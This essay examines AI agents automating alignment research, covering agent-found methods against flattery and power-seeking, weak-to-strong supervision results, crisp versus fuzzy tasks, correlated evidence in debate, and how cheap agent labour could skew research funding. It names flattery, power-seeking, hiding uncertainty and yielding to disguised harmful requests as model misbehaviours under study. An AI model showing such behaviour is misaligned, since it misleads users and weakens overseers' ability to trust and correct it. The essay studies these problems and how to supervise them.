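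The agents mostly applied known tools. On flattery, 98% of their methods used one published technique, in which a model learns from its own honest answers. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey of earlier research, the improvement on flattery fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, although they ran each version only once. The survey covered research on training and safety, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents would find a useful idea in economics or psychology. The agents proposed more original methods when another model rejected familiar ones. In wider tests, the more original method did much better on power-seeking but worse on flattery.

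Agents have also worked on a version of the supervision problem in which a weaker model has to train a stronger one. *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026) reports that human researchers recovered 23% of the performance the stronger model would otherwise lose in seven days, while nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% in five days. Calculating these percentages required knowing the right answers, which the engineer with the power grid doesn't know.

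Bowkis and colleagues distinguish such "crisp" tasks, with clear standards of success, from "fuzzy" ones, on which experts may disagree. They are most worried about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about a future system. Suppose ten papers each double the odds that a new model is safe, starting from even odds. The model is 99.9% likely to be safe if the papers are independent, but only 67% likely if all ten rely on one assumption and add nothing to one another. Agents that share the same training may produce many papers that share a mistake, and existing forms of debate do not handle connected evidence well.

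The agents that worked on the ten kinds of misbehaviour had scores to guide them. For power-seeking, 95% of their methods trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. For two other kinds, hiding uncertainty and giving in to tricks that disguise harmful requests, the agents began by training on good answers alone and switched to pairs once pairs scored better. On a fuzzy task, they would have no reliable score for deciding when to switch. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

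AI agents could change which problems people choose if they help more with checkable work than with fuzzy work. Suppose a funder has a budget of 40. A checkable project is worth 5, a fuzzy one is worth 20, and each costs 10, so the funder pays for four fuzzy projects worth 80 in total. Agents then cut the cost of a checkable project to 1 and a fuzzy one to 8, so checkable projects now give more value for money. If only six checkable projects exist, the funder can pay for all six and four fuzzy ones, for a total of 110. If there are plenty, it will pay for 40 checkable projects and no fuzzy ones, for a total of 200 if each really is worth 5. If each is worth only 1, the total is 40, half what the funder got before it had agents.

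Of the three versions of the supervision problem, AI agents will probably work most on the complexity theorists' version, because AI systems are already very good at mathematics and a computer can check a proof. The questions about human judges will still need human volunteers. Theorists could soon have many theorems about debate and very little evidence on whether engineers meet the theorems' assumptions.

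Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose or build the tests while agents search for methods. UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* calls for this kind of work, turning conceptual problems into measurable tasks. But a badly chosen test would now distort the results of hundreds of cheap experiments instead of a few expensive ones.

Researchers could measure whether agents help with translation. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving agents and non-experts research problems that were solved after the agents' training ended. Experimenters could include problems that were solved with a tool from another discipline, then count how often each team found that tool.
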